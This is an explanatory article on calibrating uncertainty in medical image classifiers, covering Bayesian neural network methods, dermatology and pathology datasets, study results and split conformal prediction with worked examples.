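# Calibrated uncertainty for medical image classifiers: Bayesian estimates, conformal sets and what the checks show

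## What does it mean for an image classifier to be uncertain?

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image, such as a photograph of a skin lesion or a scanned slide of tissue, and returns a diagnosis from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, and most return a number with the diagnosis that looks like a probability. Clinicians could use such a probability to decide, for example, whether to remove a mole. One that is 99% likely to be harmless can stay, while one that is 70% likely to be harmless should probably come off. But the number often doesn't match how frequently the network is right.

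Two families of methods are meant to make a classifier's uncertainty estimates more reliable. Bayesian methods average the predictions of many plausible networks. Conformal prediction returns a list of diagnoses instead of one, and the list contains the true diagnosis at a rate the user chooses in advance. Much of the medical evidence on both comes from dermatology, which has large public image collections.

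### From a photograph to softmax probabilities

Dermatologists examine suspicious lesions through a dermatoscope, a magnifying lens with its own lighting that removes the reflection from the skin's surface and so makes deeper structures visible. To a computer, a dermoscopic image of 600 by 450 pixels is a table of 810,000 numbers, three colour values for each pixel. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights and hands the results on. The last layer produces one score for each diagnosis on the list. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1:

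$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the score for diagnosis $k$, and $p_k$ is its softmax probability. If a network scores a lesion 2 for naevus (an ordinary mole), 1 for melanoma and 0 for benign keratosis, the softmax probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%.

The weights come from training on labelled images. Groh, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*, used a typical method. They took VGG-16, a network already trained on everyday photographs, and replaced its last layer with new ones ending in a softmax over 114 skin conditions. They then adjusted about 1.07 million of the network's 135 million weights to minimise the negative log-likelihood, the average of $-\log p$ for the correct diagnosis.

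With unlimited data, minimising this loss would push the softmax probabilities towards the true frequencies. With a limited number of images, a large network can learn to classify nearly all of its training images correctly, and the easiest way to lower the loss further is then to enlarge the scores. Doubling the three scores above raises the naevus probability from 67% to 87% and lowers the melanoma probability from 24% to 12%. This makes the network more confident but no better at telling moles from melanomas, because the ranking of the classes stays the same.

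A high softmax probability can also mislead because it reflects only how a diagnosis scores relative to the others on the list. In *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024) found pictures of plants and animals in a collection of skin photographs. A skin classifier shown a picture of a leaf must still divide 100% probability among skin diseases, and it may well assign most of it to one of them.

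### A melanoma that looks like a mole

Suppose a network gives a lesion 50% for melanoma and 50% for naevus. Two quite different situations can produce those figures.

A classifier may be uncertain because the image does not show which diagnosis is correct. *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) describes naevi (moles) as usually symmetric in colour and structure, and melanomas as usually, though not always, chaotic. A symmetric melanoma can therefore look just like a mole. If half of all lesions with this appearance are melanomas, the classifier should give a 50% probability of melanoma, and more training images would not change that. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty.

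Other kinds of information do reduce aleatoric uncertainty, such as a biopsy or the appearance of the patient's other moles. Rotemberg, Kurtansky and colleagues (2021), in *A patient-centric dataset of images and metadata for identifying melanomas*, explain that dermatologists worry less about an atypical lesion when the patient has many like it than when it stands out from the others. The amount of aleatoric uncertainty thus depends on the classifier's input as well as on the disease.

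A classifier can also be uncertain because its training data held too few similar cases, even though someone who had seen enough of them could classify the image. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and more examples of such cases reduce it. For instance, some melanomas have no pigment, and Tschandl and colleagues left completely non-pigmented lesions out of their collection. A network trained only on that collection has little basis for classifying a melanoma without pigment. Ten such networks, each started from different random weights, might agree on every training image and still disagree about this one.

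The softmax output of a single network does not distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. It can be 50–50 in either case, or 95% naevus when the uncertainty is epistemic. Bayesian methods estimate epistemic uncertainty from how much plausible networks disagree, and they average the networks' outputs to get the posterior predictive distribution.

Public datasets probably understate aleatoric uncertainty. Tschandl and colleagues excluded lesions on which the pathologist could not decide, and gave the example of a report that read "favor nevus but cannot rule out evolving melanoma in situ". Excluding such lesions is sensible for a clean benchmark, but patients who have them still need an answer in the clinic.

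### Calibration, coverage and the division of the data

A classifier's probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the diagnoses given a probability of 80% are correct. A classifier can also return a prediction set, which is a list of diagnoses, such as melanoma and naevus, instead of a single answer. Coverage is the share of cases in which the prediction set includes the true diagnosis. Interviews described in *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (2021) suggested that doctors could use such a set much like a differential diagnosis, the list of look-alike conditions they draw up before ordering further tests.

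Researchers divide their data so that they can measure all of this on images that weren't used to build the classifier. They use a training set to fit the network's weights, and often a small validation set to decide when to stop training. In conformal prediction, they also use a calibration set to choose the threshold that determines which diagnoses enter a prediction set. Despite its name, the calibration set does not necessarily make the probabilities calibrated. They use the test set only for the final measurement.

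Each set taken from an image collection leaves fewer images for the others, and the shortage is worst for rare diagnoses. *Integrating features of radiomics and CNN models for early skin cancer detection* splits 25,331 images into 64% for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing. Even with no images set aside for calibration, that leaves only 48 test images of dermatofibroma, a benign growth, so each one changes the measured accuracy for that diagnosis by about two percentage points. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) used 500 calibration images from HAM10000, the collection of Tschandl and colleagues. A random sample of 500 from that collection would include about six dermatofibromas.

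Splitting images carelessly into training and test sets can also make a classifier look better than it is. HAM10000 has 10,015 images but only 7,470 lesions, by Abhishek and colleagues' count, because the clinics photographed many lesions from several angles or at several magnifications. DermaMNIST, a popular miniature version, was split without regard to this, so 641 lesions have images in both the training and test sets. A network can score well on the test images of these lesions by recognising the lesion. Abhishek and colleagues also found that Groh and colleagues had reported their accuracy on the same images they used to choose the best point in training, which tends to inflate the result.

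### The datasets that recur

Five public collections account for much of the research. The first four show skin, and the fifth shows lymph nodes.

| Dataset | Images | Labels | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | 10,015 dermoscopic images | 7 diagnoses | 6,705 naevi, 1,113 melanomas, 115 dermatofibromas |
| ISIC 2019 | 25,331 dermoscopic images for training, 8,238 for testing | 8 diagnoses, plus an "unknown" class in the test images only | 12,875 naevi, 4,522 melanomas, 239 dermatofibromas (training images) |
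| ISIC 2020 | 33,126 dermoscopic images from 2,056 patients | Melanoma or benign | 584 melanomas (1.8%) |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 16,577 ordinary clinical photographs | 114 conditions | 53 to 653 images per condition; 7,755 images of the two lightest skin types, 2,168 of the two darkest |
| CAMELYON17 | 1,000 microscope slides from five Dutch centres | 4 grades of cancer spread | Of 500 training slides, 323 without metastases, 35 with isolated tumour cells only |

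The images in HAM10000 come from a university department in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland. Pathologists confirmed the diagnosis for 53.3% of them. The other labels are based on follow-up visits, expert consensus or microscopy of living skin.

The 2019 and 2020 datasets of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) come from its yearly competitions. ISIC 2019 contains HAM10000, so good results on both are not independent confirmation. Its other main source is *BCN20000* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2019), a collection of 19,424 images of 5,583 lesions assembled at a Barcelona hospital. Many of the lesions are in awkward places such as nails and mucous membranes. The class counts in the table come from *AI Techniques of Dermoscopy Image Analysis* and add up to the official total from ISIC (2019).

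The unknown class sets the 2019 competition apart. According to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*, 2,047 of the 8,238 test images belong to it, so about a quarter of the test images show conditions absent from the official training images. Combalia, Rotemberg and colleagues wrote in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* that earlier comparisons of AI with dermatologists had not adequately tested this situation.

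ISIC 2020 records which images belong to the same patient, so researchers can keep all of a patient's images on one side of a split. Rotemberg and colleagues acknowledge that a clerical error produced 425 exact duplicates. About 94% of the lesions never had a biopsy, and their benign label is based on monitoring or expert opinion.

The Fitzpatrick17k dataset is named after the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skain into six types from lightest to darkest. Groh and colleagues gathered its photographs from two online atlases. The photographs cover 114 conditions, 25 of which have no example on type 6 skin. A dermatologist who checked 504 images judged 69.0% of them clearly diagnostic of the stated condition and 3.4% plainly mislabelled. Abhishek and colleagues examined the 1,425 most similar pairs of images and confirmed 1,402 as duplicates. In 93 of the 1,425 pairs the two images have different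 diagnoses, and if they are copies of the same photograph, no classifier can be right about both.

Litjens, Bandi and colleagues built CAMELYON17 to capture differences between laboratories (*1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients*, 2018). Its slides came from five centres with varying staining and were scanned with three scanner models, so researchers can train a classifier on slides from some centres and test it on slides from another. A slide has about 10 gigapixels, and studies usually cut it into small patches. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* could therefore use 10,000 calibration points from a collection of 1,000 slides.

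Accuracy alone is a poor measure here because the classes in the table are imbalanced. A program that labelled every image "naevus" would be right on 67% of HAM10000, and one that labelled every image "benign" would be right on 98% of ISIC 2020. For this reason, ISIC ranked its 2019 entries by balanced accuracy, which is calculated by averaging the accuracy for each diagnosis.

The mix of diagnoses also affects what a probability means. Melanomas make up 11% of HAM10000 and 1.8% of ISIC 2020. Suppose a perfectly calibrated network gives a lesion a 50% chance of being melanoma under the first mix. If melanomas and other lesions looked the same in both collections and only the proportions differed, Bayes' rule would put the chance at about 13% under the second. Groh and colleagues deliberately changed the mix by showing their network rare conditions more often during training. This helps the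 network recognise those conditions, but its softmax probabilities then apply to an artificial population in which every condition is equally common.

### How accurate skin classifiers are now

By 2019, the best algorithms in an ISIC competition had outscored expert dermatologists on single images, though Combalia and colleagues noted that the algorithms tended to do worse on images from sources missing from the HAM10000 dataset. On newer tests, which use harder and more varied cases, the experts again do better than the algorithms.

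Anriot and colleagues published one such test in *JAMA Dermatology* in June 2026. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) reports that 652 physicians worked on a pool of 1,117 cases, which deliberately included rare and difficult lesions and images of uneven quality. They chose among nine diagnostic categories. Dermatologists with more than ten years' experience of dermoscopy were right in 74.2% of cases, and physicians with less than a year's experience were right in 59.1%. PanDerm, a large model pre-trained for dermatology, reached 72.2% from dermoscopic images alone, and an older convolutional network reached 56.7%.

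PanDerm's accuracy fell to 66.3% when it was also given clinical photographs and patient details. Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the investigators partly attributed this to a distribution shift, because the clinical photographs in the test were more complex than those in the model's training data. Most of the patients were of European ancestry, so the figures may not apply to darker skin.

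General-purpose AI models do even worse at this task. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, the dermatologist Magnus Lynch (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 a clinical and a dermoscopic image of each of 200 lesions, drawn at random within six diagnoses and all confirmed by biopsy. The models diagnosed 84 and 85 lesions correctly, or about 42%. Inception v3, a 2015 network design that Lynch fine-tuned on 68,011 public skin images, got 125 right (62%). Before fine-tuning, Lynch removed all other photographs of the test lesions and patients from the training data.

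With 200 lesions, a gap of 20 points is well beyond chance. The melanoma results (13 of 30 for the older network against 8 and 11) are too close to rank the three. The lesions were also harder to classify than those in everyday practice, because even the harmless ones had looked suspicious enough for someone to remove.

The best classifier in the first test was wrong in more than a quarter of cases, and the best in the second was wrong in more than a third, so it matters whether a doctor can tell which answers to doubt. In one of Lynch's cases, GPT-6 Astra diagnosed an invasive melanoma with very little pigment as basal cell carcinoma, with 95% confidence. The model stated that figure on request, so it is not a softmax probability. A single error like this does not prove the confidence wrong, since one in twenty answers given at 95% confidence should be mistaken, and checking it takes many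 cases.

The older network missed 17 melanomas, and for 14 of them its first choice was a mole or a seborrhoeic keratosis, both harmless. When Lynch counted second choices too, the network's score over all 200 lesions rose from 125 to 173, so the right diagnosis was its second choice in 48 cases. Always listing two diagnoses would still miss 27 lesions and would add a needless alternative wherever the first answer was already reliable. A more useful list would be short for easy images and longer for hard ones.

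## How does a Bayesian network estimate its own uncertainty?

Ordinary training ends with a single setting of the network's weights. With millions of weights and a few thousand images, many other settings would fit the training images about as well, and some of them would give the next patient a different diagnosis. A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of these different settings.

### From prior to posterior predictive

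The calculation starts with a prior, $p(w)$, which is a probability distribution over the weights $w$ chosen before any training. The likelihood, $p(D \mid w)$, is the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to the correct labels of the training images $D$. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{\int p(D \mid w')\,p(w')\,dw'}$$

A setting of the weights has a high posterior probability if it fits the labels well and was plausible to begin with.

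In ordinary training, engineers usually add a penalty on large weights, known as weight decay, to the loss. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) explains that this penalty amounts to a Gaussian prior centred on zero. The weights that minimise the penalised loss are therefore the most probable setting under the posterior. Ordinary training looks for this one setting and does not estimate the rest of the posterior.

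For a new image $x$, a Bayesian network averages the softmax probabilities over all settings of the weights, in proportion to their posterior probability. This average is the posterior predictive:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w_s)$$

Suppose only three settings of the network's weights were possible, with posterior probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and that they gave a lesion melanoma probabilities of 10%, 20% and 60%, respectively. The posterior predictive probability of melanoma would be 23%. An ordinary network would output 10%, because it uses only the most probable setting.

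Nobody can compute these integrals exactly for a network with millions of weights. The right-hand side of the formula approximates them by averaging the outputs of $S$ networks drawn from the posterior, or from a distribution close to it.

### How to get the sampled networks

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, $q(w)$. Usually each weight gets its own Gaussian, with its own mean and standard deviation, independent of the other weights. At each training step, the program draws weights from $q$, runs some images through the resulting network, and adjusts the means and standard deviations to reduce this loss:

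$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(D \mid w)\right] + \mathrm{KL}\left[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\right]$$

The first term is small when the sampled networks fit the labels. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ is from the prior. It grows as the standard deviations shrink towards zero, which keeps $q$ from collapsing onto a single setting. After training, each draw from $q$ gives one network. Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente drew 80 networks per image in *Confidence–Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026).

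Treating the weights as independent tends to make the approximate posterior $q$ too narrow. If the network's output depends only on the sum of two weights, one can rise while the other falls, and the true posterior is a long diagonal ridge. Two independent Gaussians must both be narrow to fit inside the ridge, so networks sampled from $q$ resemble one another more than networks sampled from the true posterior would.

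One way to reduce computation is to treat only the last layer as uncertain. In *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024) train the earlier layers as usual and learn a Gaussian distribution over the weights that turn their output into scores, so an image passes through the network only once. However, the method misses uncertainty in the earlier layers. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) points out that such a classifier can express uncertainty only around boundaries that are linear in the features those layers compute. If the layers never learned to pick out the features of a melanoma without pigment, modelling uncertainty in the last layer may not reveal that gap.

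Monte Carlo dropout needs no new kind of training. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network during training to discourage overfitting, and engineers normally disable it afterwards. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on when the network makes predictions. Each pass of an image then uses a network with a different random set of units switched off, and the passes serve as samples from an approximate posterior. The method is still popular in dermatology. For example, *Morphology-guided attention networks for explainable skin cancer detection under clinical uncertainty* (Sajid, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mark lesions for expert review.

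How much the thinned networks' predictions differ depends on the share of units switched off, which the designer picks. Mobiny, Singh and Nguyen (2019), in *Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, chose the share that gave the best accuracy, which was 20%, 40% or 50% depending on the architecture. There's no particular reason why the share that gives the best accuracy should also make the predictions differ by the right amount.

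*Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) tested this on simple curves, with a gap in the middle of the training data, and compared dropout with two standard Bayesian methods. The standard methods became less certain inside the gap, as they should, while the spread from dropout stayed about the same everywhere. Combining dropout networks trained from different random starts restored much of the missing uncertainty. These were small networks fitted to artificial data, and the researchers want more experiments before anyone rejects the method. But a rare type of lesion also leaves a gap in the training data, so the result is a reason for caution.

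To build a deep ensemble, an engineer trains the same architecture several times, often five, from different random initial weights and averages the outputs. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) introduced this as a non-Bayesian alternative. It is Bayesian only in a loose sense, because the mix of networks depends on the random starts and the training procedure, and no step weights the networks by posterior probability. For example, logistic regression with weight decay has a loss with a single minimum, so every member would end up with the same weights. The ensemble would show no epistemic uncertainty even after ten training images, when the posterior is still wide. The members of a deep ensemble can disagree because a deep network's loss has many minima.

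The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network. It measures how sharply the penalised loss, summed over the training images, curves upwards around the trained weights, and fits a Gaussian to match. If moving a weight by $d$ raises the loss by $50d^2$, the second derivative is 100 and the weight's standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. If the loss rises by only $0.5d^2$, the data hardly constrain the weight, and its standard deviation is 1.

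With many weights, the second derivatives form a matrix. For a network with 100 million weights, that matrix would have 10 quadrillion entries, so engineers simplify it or apply the method to the last layer only. They can then draw networks from the Gaussian, although Daxberger and colleagues note that with some simplified matrices, a linear approximation of the network gives better predictions than sampling does. The Gaussian also describes only one peak of the posterior, whereas an ensemble can cover several.

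| Method | Extra training | Work per image |
|---|---|---|
| Variational inference, all weights | Twice as many values to learn | $S$ passes |
| Variational inference, last layer | Almost none | One pass |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None if the network already uses dropout | $S$ passes |
| Deep ensemble | $S$ complete trainings | $S$ passes, through $S$ stored networks |
| Laplace approximation, last layer | One curvature calculation after training | One pass through the earlier layers |

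The extra passes need not take long. Mobiny and colleagues ran ten dropout passes as a single batch on an ordinary desktop graphics card in under 100 milliseconds.

### Separating ambiguity from disagreement

Averaging the networks hides whether they agreed. To recover this, researchers use entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Entropy is 0 when one diagnosis has all the probability and 1 bit when two diagnoses have 50% each. The entropy of the posterior predictive, or predictive entropy, splits into two parts:

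$$H\!\left(\frac{1}{S}\sum_s p_s\right) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_s H(p_s) + I$$

Here $p_s$ stands for the softmax probabilities from network $s$. The first part, the expected entropy, is the average uncertainty of the individual networks, and it estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder, $I$, is the mutual information between the diagnosis and the weights, and it estimates epistemic uncertainty. It is zero when all the networks give the same probabilities.

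Take two lesions that could each be a melanoma or a naevus, and three sampled networks:

| | Melanoma probability from each network | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion A | 58%, 60%, 62% | 60% | 0.971 | 0.970 | 0.001 |
| Lesion B | 95%, 75%, 10% | 60% | 0.971 | 0.522 | 0.449 |

A doctor who saw only the average could not tell lesion A from lesion B. All the networks rate lesion A as ambiguous, so a biopsy would help more than extra training images. For lesion B, one network gives melanoma a probability near 1, while another gives naevus a probability near 1. The training images evidently do not determine how to classify such a lesion, so someone who has seen more lesions like it should examine it.

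The split depends heavily on how the networks were sampled. *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2025) compared methods for estimating uncertainty when outlining tumours. On the same images, mutual information made up about 22% of the predictive entropy with Monte Carlo dropout and about 62% with a deep ensemble, so at least one of these figures is a poor estimate of the epistemic share. Networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake. If the training data include no melanomas without pigment, all the networks may confidently classify one as a naevus, and the mutual information will be close to zero.

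Medical studies often don't separate these two kinds of uncertainty. Mobiny and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both use predictive entropy, so a lesion they count as uncertain may be unlike the training images, or it may be a familiar type that resembles another.

### Credible sets and their missing guarantee

The posterior predictive also gives a list of diagnoses, called a credible set. The list starts with the most probable diagnosis and adds the next most probable until the total probability reaches a target. If a lesion has 62% for naevus, 27% for melanoma, 8% for benign keratosis and 3% for everything else, the running total is 62%, 89% and then 97%, so the 95% credible set contains the first three. A lesion with 96% for naevus gets a set containing only naevus.

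At least 95% of such sets would contain the true diagnosis if the prior described how the true weights arose, real diagnoses followed the softmax probabilities at those weights, and the posterior were exact. The posterior predictive would then be the correct probability of each diagnosis given the data. Medical image classifiers do not meet these conditions.

A model limited to the eight named diagnoses in ISIC 2019 is wrong for about a quarter of the test images, which show other conditions, so no set drawn from those eight could cover more than about 75% of the images. Common training practices also distort the likelihood. Mobiny and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both weighted each diagnosis in the loss in inverse proportion to its frequency. In HAM10000, this makes one dermatofibroma image count as much as about 58 naevus images. The posterior therefore applies to an artificial mix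 of diagnoses, as do the softmax probabilities of Groh and colleagues' network.

Hardly anyone has a prior belief about the value of an individual weight, so the prior is chosen for convenience, and a Gaussian centred on zero is popular mainly because it is easy to work with. Its width affects how much the sampled networks differ, and Daxberger and colleagues report that tuning it usually helps. In *Benchmarking common uncertainty estimation methods with histopathological images under domain shift*, Mehrtens, Kurz and colleagues (2023) tuned how strongly the prior influenced their variational network, along with settings such as the learning rate. This is sensible engineering, but a prior tuned to improve the results no longer represents what anyone believed beforehand.

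Approximating the posterior can also make credible sets too small. A Gaussian around one peak leaves out the other peaks, and independent Gaussians are often too narrow. Either error can make the posterior predictive overconfident. Suppose a network gives each of a group of lesions a 97% probability of being a naevus, but only 85% of them are naevi. Their 95% credible sets contain only naevus, so they miss the true diagnosis for 15% of the lesions. Conformal prediction adds a comparison with labelled cases, which the construction of a credible set does not include.

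### Results on medical images

An early study on skin lesions showed what people hoped to gain from these methods. Mobiny and colleagues trained DenseNet-169, a convolutional network, on HAM10000 and kept all images of a lesion on the same side of the split. Averaging ten dropout passes raised accuracy from 81.35% to 83.59%. They then ranked the test images by predictive entropy and set aside the most uncertain for a dermatologist. The network was right on 90% of the remaining images after referring 25% of them, and on 95% after referring 40%. (The paper's discussion gives smaller shares, 20% and 25%, for the same accuracies.)

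The reported team accuracy of almost 90%, with about 35% of cases referred, assumes a dermatologist who is right 80% of the time. No dermatologist took part. The calculation uses the same 80% for the referred lesions, which may well be harder for people too. With a beginner assumed to be right 60% of the time, the network did better alone than with the beginner.

Referral did not improve accuracy for melanoma or dermatofibroma, because the network's uncertainty was not reliably higher when it misclassified these lesions. The small number of test images, roughly 23, could explain the result for dermatofibroma, but it is a less likely explanation for melanoma, which had more than 200.

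Mobiny and colleagues compared their referrals with random ones, which are easy to beat. A single ordinary network can also rank its cases by the softmax probability of its top diagnosis, and Mehrtens and colleagues used this as their baseline on CAMELYON17. They trained networks to recognise tumour in small patches of tissue and tested them on slides from the training clinics and from new ones. In one split, the new clinics used a scanner model that was also in the training data, and in the other they used scanner models that were not. The table shows the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of patches rejected as uncertain, where higher is better.

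| Method | Familiar scanner: training clinics | Familiar scanner: new clinics | New scanners: training clinics | New scanners: new clinics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.911 | 0.938 | 0.906 | 0.940 |
| Deep ensemble of 5 | 0.917 | 0.935 | 0.918 | 0.964 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.912 | 0.947 | 0.886 | 0.961 |
| Variational inference | 0.916 | 0.947 | 0.895 | 0.964 |

Every other method beat the single network at clinics with new scanners, but in the same split, dropout and variational inference did worse than the single network at the training clinics. Repeated trainings of the single network differed by about 0.01 to 0.02, so many of the gaps between methods are too small to be meaningful. At new clinics, the single network and its ensemble had the best-calibrated probabilities. Mehrtens and colleagues concluded that dropout and variational inference often matched the single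 network or improved on it only slightly. They recommended ensembles, which improved results fairly consistently.

Another pathology study, *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology*, reports that a measure computed from a single plain network's softmax score was less affected by a change of hospital than the established uncertainty methods were.

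A larger and more recent study, *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues, 2026), found that dropout does add information beyond the network's own confidence. They trained a network on 137,593 chest radiographs to detect eight findings, then measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is chance. The figure was 0.74 using the network's confidence alone and 0.77 after adding the spread of 30 dropout passes. With a test set of 42,928 images, this gain is clearly more than noise, but it is small and comes from one hospital. The spread also shrank as they added training images, as epistemic uncertainty should. This is consistent with the results of Djupskås and colleagues if dropout reflects the total amount of training data better than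 it reflects where data are missing.

Hauke and colleagues then passed 500 cases to an AI agent that could accept each answer or send it for checking. When the agent received the raw probabilities and spreads, it accepted wrong answers on 8.5% of the less reliable findings. Given a simple warning flag computed from the same numbers, the agent lowered that rate to 2.7%. A flag based on confidence alone also helped the agent catch more errors than the raw numbers did, so the format accounted for much of the benefit.

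Variational inference has had mixed results too. Xu and colleagues trained a variational network to sort chest radiographs into pneumonia, COVID-19 and normal. It was 95% accurate, but only 43% of its answers were either right and certain or wrong and uncertain. So more than half of its answers were correct but marked as uncertain, and a doctor who rechecked every uncertain case would waste a lot of time. Monte Carlo dropout reached 63% on the same measure, with an accuracy of 93%.

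Their remedy is an extra term in the loss that penalises confident errors and hesitant correct answers. It raised the figure to 90% and accuracy to 97%. The gain comes from training directly on right and wrong answers, and the resulting distribution over weights no longer approximates the original posterior. The network also remained weak on unfamiliar diseases. When Xu and colleagues added 8,500 radiographs of conditions absent from training, predictive entropy separated them from familiar cases no better than plain confidence did. Both scored 0.71 on the same scale, where 0.5 is chance. Further adjusting the probabilities after training raised the scores to 0.745 for entropy and 0.72 for confidence.

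On HAM10000, with one image per lesion, the extra term raised accuracy from 81% to 85% and balanced accuracy from 64% to 66%. The adjustment after training then reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 9.25% to 7.54%, but a similar measure of the gap between entropy and the error rate worsened from 6.11% to 9.59%. The test set for all these figures had 754 lesions, including 62 melanomas and 8 dermatofibromas.

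## How does conformal prediction guarantee coverage?

Conformal prediction first tests the network on labelled images it was not trained on, then uses the results to determine which diagnoses to list. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed the idea from the late 1990s. Most people now use split conformal prediction, a version from 2002, because it requires training only one network.

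### The algorithm, worked on 19 images

Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a procedure that takes only a few lines of code:

1. Train the network, then leave it unchanged.
2. Choose a conformal score $s(x, y)$, which is higher the worse diagnosis $y$ fits image $x$ according to the network. The simplest choice is one minus the softmax probability of $y$.
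3. Compute the score of the true diagnosis for each of the $n$ images in the calibration set.
4. Sort these scores and take the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest as the threshold $\hat q$. The brackets mean rounding up.
5. For a new image, compute the score of every diagnosis on the list. The prediction set contains all those that score $\hat q$ or less.

With 19 calibration images and α = 0.1, the target is 90% coverage and the threshold is the 18th smallest score, since (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If that score is 0.78, a prediction set includes every diagnosis with a softmax probability of at least 1 − 0.78 = 0.22, or 22%.

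Suppose the new image shows the lesion from the credible-set example, with probabilities of 62% for naevus, 27% for melanoma and 8% for benign keratosis. Naevus scores 0.38 and melanoma 0.73, so the conformal set includes both. It excludes benign keratosis, which scores 0.92. A 90% credible set would have included benign keratosis, because naevus and melanoma together reach only 89%.

A calibration set can be too small to give a usable threshold. With eight images and a 90% coverage target, the threshold would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so the prediction set must include every diagnosis to guarantee coverage. A 90% target needs at least nine calibration images, and a 95% target needs at least 19.

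### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, and so are cases sampled randomly without replacement from a fixed archive.

Add the new lesion to the 19 calibration images and compute the score of its true diagnosis, which nobody knows yet. If no two of the 20 scores are equal, exchangeability makes the new score equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. The prediction set contains the true diagnosis exactly when the new score is no higher than the 18th smallest calibration score. That happens when the new score ranks 18th or lower among all 20, and the probability of this is 18/20, or 90%. For any $n$, with $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ no larger than $n$,

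$$P(\text{true diagnosis in set}) = P\left(S_{n+1} \le S_{(k)}\right) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $S_{n+1}$ is the new score and $S_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest calibration score.

The denominator is $n+1$ because the new case is ranked along with the $n$ calibration cases. With ten calibration images and a target of 90% coverage, the conformal formula sets the threshold at the tenth smallest score, and a new score has a 10/11 chance (91%) of falling at or below it. Leaving the new case out of the ranking would put the threshold at the ninth smallest score, since nine of the ten calibration images score no higher, but a new score would then have only a 9/11 chance (82%) of falling at or below the threshold.

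Rounding up can therefore push coverage above the target, but by less than $1/(n+1)$ if there are no ties. With 500 calibration images and a 90% target, average coverage then lies between 90% and 90.2%. Ties can raise it further but never lower it below the target.

The coverage guarantee does not depend on the network's accuracy. If the scores were random noise, 90% prediction sets would still have the promised coverage, but they would be useless because they would contain an average of 6.3 out of seven possible diagnoses. A more accurate network gives smaller sets for the same coverage.

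The argument requires that the network and the score be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration images. If the network has trained on other photographs of the lesions in the calibration set, as can happen with DermaMNIST's split, the calibration scores will tend to be lower than those of new patients, and the threshold will be too low. Reusing the calibration set for other decisions can also undermine the guarantee. In an exercise in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) ask readers to explain why the guarantee no longer holds if someone compares two models on the calibration set and keeps the better one. A distribution shift between calibration and use also breaks exchangeability.

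### Three conformal scores

The simple score, one minus the label's probability, is often called the threshold score because it applies a single cutoff to the softmax probabilities. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016) developed the approach. Angelopoulos and Bates note that it gives the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard cases too rarely and easy cases too often.

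Coverage can differ between easy and hard cases even when the network's probabilities are exactly right. Suppose 80% of lesions are easy, with probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% for three diagnoses, and 20% are hard, with 58%, 22% and 20%. With a cutoff of 58%, every lesion's set contains one diagnosis. Coverage is 98% for easy lesions and 58% for hard ones, which averages to exactly 90%. This meets a 90% guarantee, but a doctor couldn't tell from the size of the sets which lesions are hard.

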